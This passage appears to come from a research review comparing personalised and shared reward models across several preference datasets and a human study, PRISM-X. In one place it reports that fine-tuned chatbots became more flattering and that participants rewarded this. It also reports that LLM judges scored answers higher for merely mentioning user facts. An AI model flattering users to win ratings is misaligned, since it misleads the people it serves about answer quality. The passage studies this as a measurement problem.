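Kang calls the empirical evidence for personalised alignment mixed, and the other comparisons support this. Rezk and colleagues trained seven personal reward models and a shared one on PRISM, then tested them on participants who had not contributed to the shared parameters. The shared model was right 77.9% of the time. The best personal model, Shenfeld and colleagues' PReF, reached 74.3%, and the worst reached 52.8%.

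The ranking depends on which shared model we use as the baseline. Rezk and colleagues also trained a version of the shared model that averages the reward over all the words of an answer instead of reading it off at the end. Five of the seven personal models beat its score of 62.1%. The absolute figures are also puzzling. *PEBS* (2026) reports 64.0% on new PRISM participants for a shared model with seven billion parameters, and about three points less for one with half a billion. Rezk and colleagues' model also had half a billion parameters, so they must have chosen or processed the pairs differently.

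Rezk and colleagues found the opposite pattern on TL;DR, a set of human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. PAL, a personal method, scored 87.0% and LoRe scored 82.6%, compared with 73.7% for the shared model. This is the largest gain for personal reward models on real people's choices in these studies. Each new annotator supplied about 100 comparisons, against about 15 for each new PRISM participant. Rezk and colleagues also describe the differences between TL;DR annotators as simple matters of style.

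Dong and colleagues saw little such gain on TL;DR, using the five annotators who had given the most judgements and a much larger language model. The accuracies of different methods differed by as much as 36% on P-SOUPS, where simulated users always disagree, while all but one of the methods performed about equally well on TL;DR. The majority's choice already agreed with each of the five annotators 81% to 87% of the time, so a sufficiently good shared model might match much of the improvement that Rezk and colleagues observed, though they studied more annotators. Some of the disagreement may also be noise. The five annotators were not unanimous on 49% of pairs, but five people with identical tastes would disagree on about half of the pairs if each made a mistake on 13% of them.

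The way a test's pairs are made can also favour personal or shared models. In *Pref-LaMP*, a dataset by Rezk and colleagues, the preferred text is a researcher's title for their own paper, and the rejected text is another researcher's title for a similar paper. A shared model can succeed by checking which title fits the abstract, and it scored as well as the best personal one. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) takes real choices from PRISM and Arena but keeps only those where a language model rated the prompt suitable for personalisation and five automated judges disagreed on the pair. This filtering removes many of the choices on which a shared model would do well.

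*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 real questions, one per user, each with a list of the points the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Gemini-3-Flash also achieved the highest accuracy of any model in any subject area, 75.94%. The main test did not give the models the user's profile, and each user had only one question, so the personal methods had almost no information about individual users. Two of them still beat a shared Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data by nine or ten points on questions about lifestyle, but that lead can't reflect knowledge of the individual user. An ordinary shared reward model of the same size, trained on other data, did about as well or better.

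| Test | Source of the choices | Shared model | Best personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Rezk and colleagues | 139 new participants | 77.9% | 74.3% |
| TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues | 31 new annotators | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues | Researchers' own titles against other people's | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues | Machine-written answers that follow or avoid the user's list | 58–61%, depending on the subject | 60–68% |

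### Asking people to judge

Predicting recorded choices is only an indirect test of whether personalisation serves people. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to judge chatbots, some of them trained on their earlier ratings. Each participant wrote prompts and talked to four anonymous models side by side. One was an off-the-shelf Llama model, and the second was the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third also received a learned set of numbers for the individual participant, which was a weighted mixture of shared components. The fourth had a written profile of the participant in its prompt.

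| Model | Chosen as best after the first answer | Average rating compared with the off-the-shelf model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with personal component | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Off-the-shelf | 22.0% | – |
| Written profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal component added 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant gain. The personal model's lead after the first answer narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and its lead in the final rankings was not significant. The personal model won about 53% of the first rounds that were won by one of the two fine-tuned models.

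Some of the fine-tuned models' appeal came from their longer answers. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personal model kept a significant advantage over the off-the-shelf one, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. This is the best evidence that a personal component can capture something real about a person. But fine-tuning also made the models more flattering, and participants rewarded flattery, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean that a model serves a person's values better.

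The simulated twins reproduced the overall ranking of the four models well. Their scores had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the human scores, although a high correlation is easy to get with only four models. The twins that read the participants' own conversations put the pooled model ahead of the personal one, which reversed the human result on the comparison that matters most here. They picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, and the twins that held their own conversations picked it 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulator was GPT-4o, which is an old model by now, and newer ones may come closer.

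Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested a different kind of personalisation, in which language models inferred facts about 47 people from their real chatbot conversations and used the relevant ones to tailor answers to new prompts. Human judges preferred the tailored answer to a generic one in 45.4% of cases, and the other 54.6% were ties or wins for the generic answer. All five language models used as judges scored the tailored answers higher than the human judges did, and some gave an answer a higher score just for mentioning a fact about the user. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and the human ratings was about 0.37, but the human judges' ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with each other. The human judges were three hired annotators who had to guess what somebody else would find helpful, and the users themselves might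 have judged differently.

Studies of people's own writing give more encouraging results. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, had a language model write many candidate texts and trained a small network to pick the one whose wording overlapped most with what the user had written. On all nine datasets, it chose better than general-purpose reward models more than 200 times its size. Part of that advantage comes from training on the task, since a large reward model given the same training did even better. Rezk and colleagues also found that a model with seven billion parameters wrote titles closer to a researcher's own when its prompt included some of their earlier titles. A person's writing evidently contains usable information about their style, but these tests measure similarity to what people write, and some people may not want an assistant to write the way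 they do.

### Why personal terms add so little

The simplest explanation for the null result is that people's tastes differ only slightly on the answers they were shown. The narrow gap between the personal and pooled models in PRISM-X is consistent with this. But even real differences improve held-out accuracy only when they reverse the predicted choice. Suppose the reward gap between two answers is 1.5 for Anna and 0.5 for Ben, so Anna picks the higher-reward answer 82% of the time and Ben picks it 62% of the time. The best prediction for both is still that answer, so a model that captures their tastes perfectly predicts no more choices correctly than a pooled model.

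A shortage of comparisons could plausibly explain the PRISM result. *Drift* notes that PRISM participants contributed at most 50 comparisons each, and describes this as too few to build a personal reward model reliable enough to test against. A shortage is a less plausible explanation for Community Alignment, where even 250 comparisons brought no gain. Still, 250 may be too few to detect subtle tastes, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of a taste's strength. A taste one-tenth as strong takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

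Poor embeddings could also be responsible. The frozen reward model learned from many people's pooled choices, and it may have discarded features on which people differ. Planting a signal in the embedding can't test this, because doing so guarantees that the signal is there. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the language model instead of relying on frozen embeddings, and the personal component still added only a little. However, Eldagla and colleagues tried only one reward model, so another might preserve more of these features.

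Noise alone probably doesn't explain this. In PRISM-X, people's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations had a Kendall correlation of 0.57, so the two put about 79% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. By the formula for repeated choices, a perfect personal model could predict between 79% and 88% of choices. The shared direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to PRISM was right 63% of the time, which leaves at least 16 points to gain. People compared whole conversations and gave both judgements in one sitting, so they may be less consistent about single answers on different days. A better shared model might also close part of the gap without any personal terms.

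Selection may hide real differences between users. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and the test comparisons come from the same kinds of prompts as the training ones. If medical experts ask most of the medical questions and like jargon, a shared model can predict their choices from the topic alone. Kirk and colleagues suggest that their pooled model may have benefited in this way, since participants could have returned to the topics they had raised two years before. A personal term would help when a patient asked the same question as an expert, but the test set contains few such cases. The signal planted in PRISM doesn't address this problem, because it didn't influence what participants asked. Community Alignment's shared prompts avoid it, but they account for only about a tenth of that dataset's comparisons.
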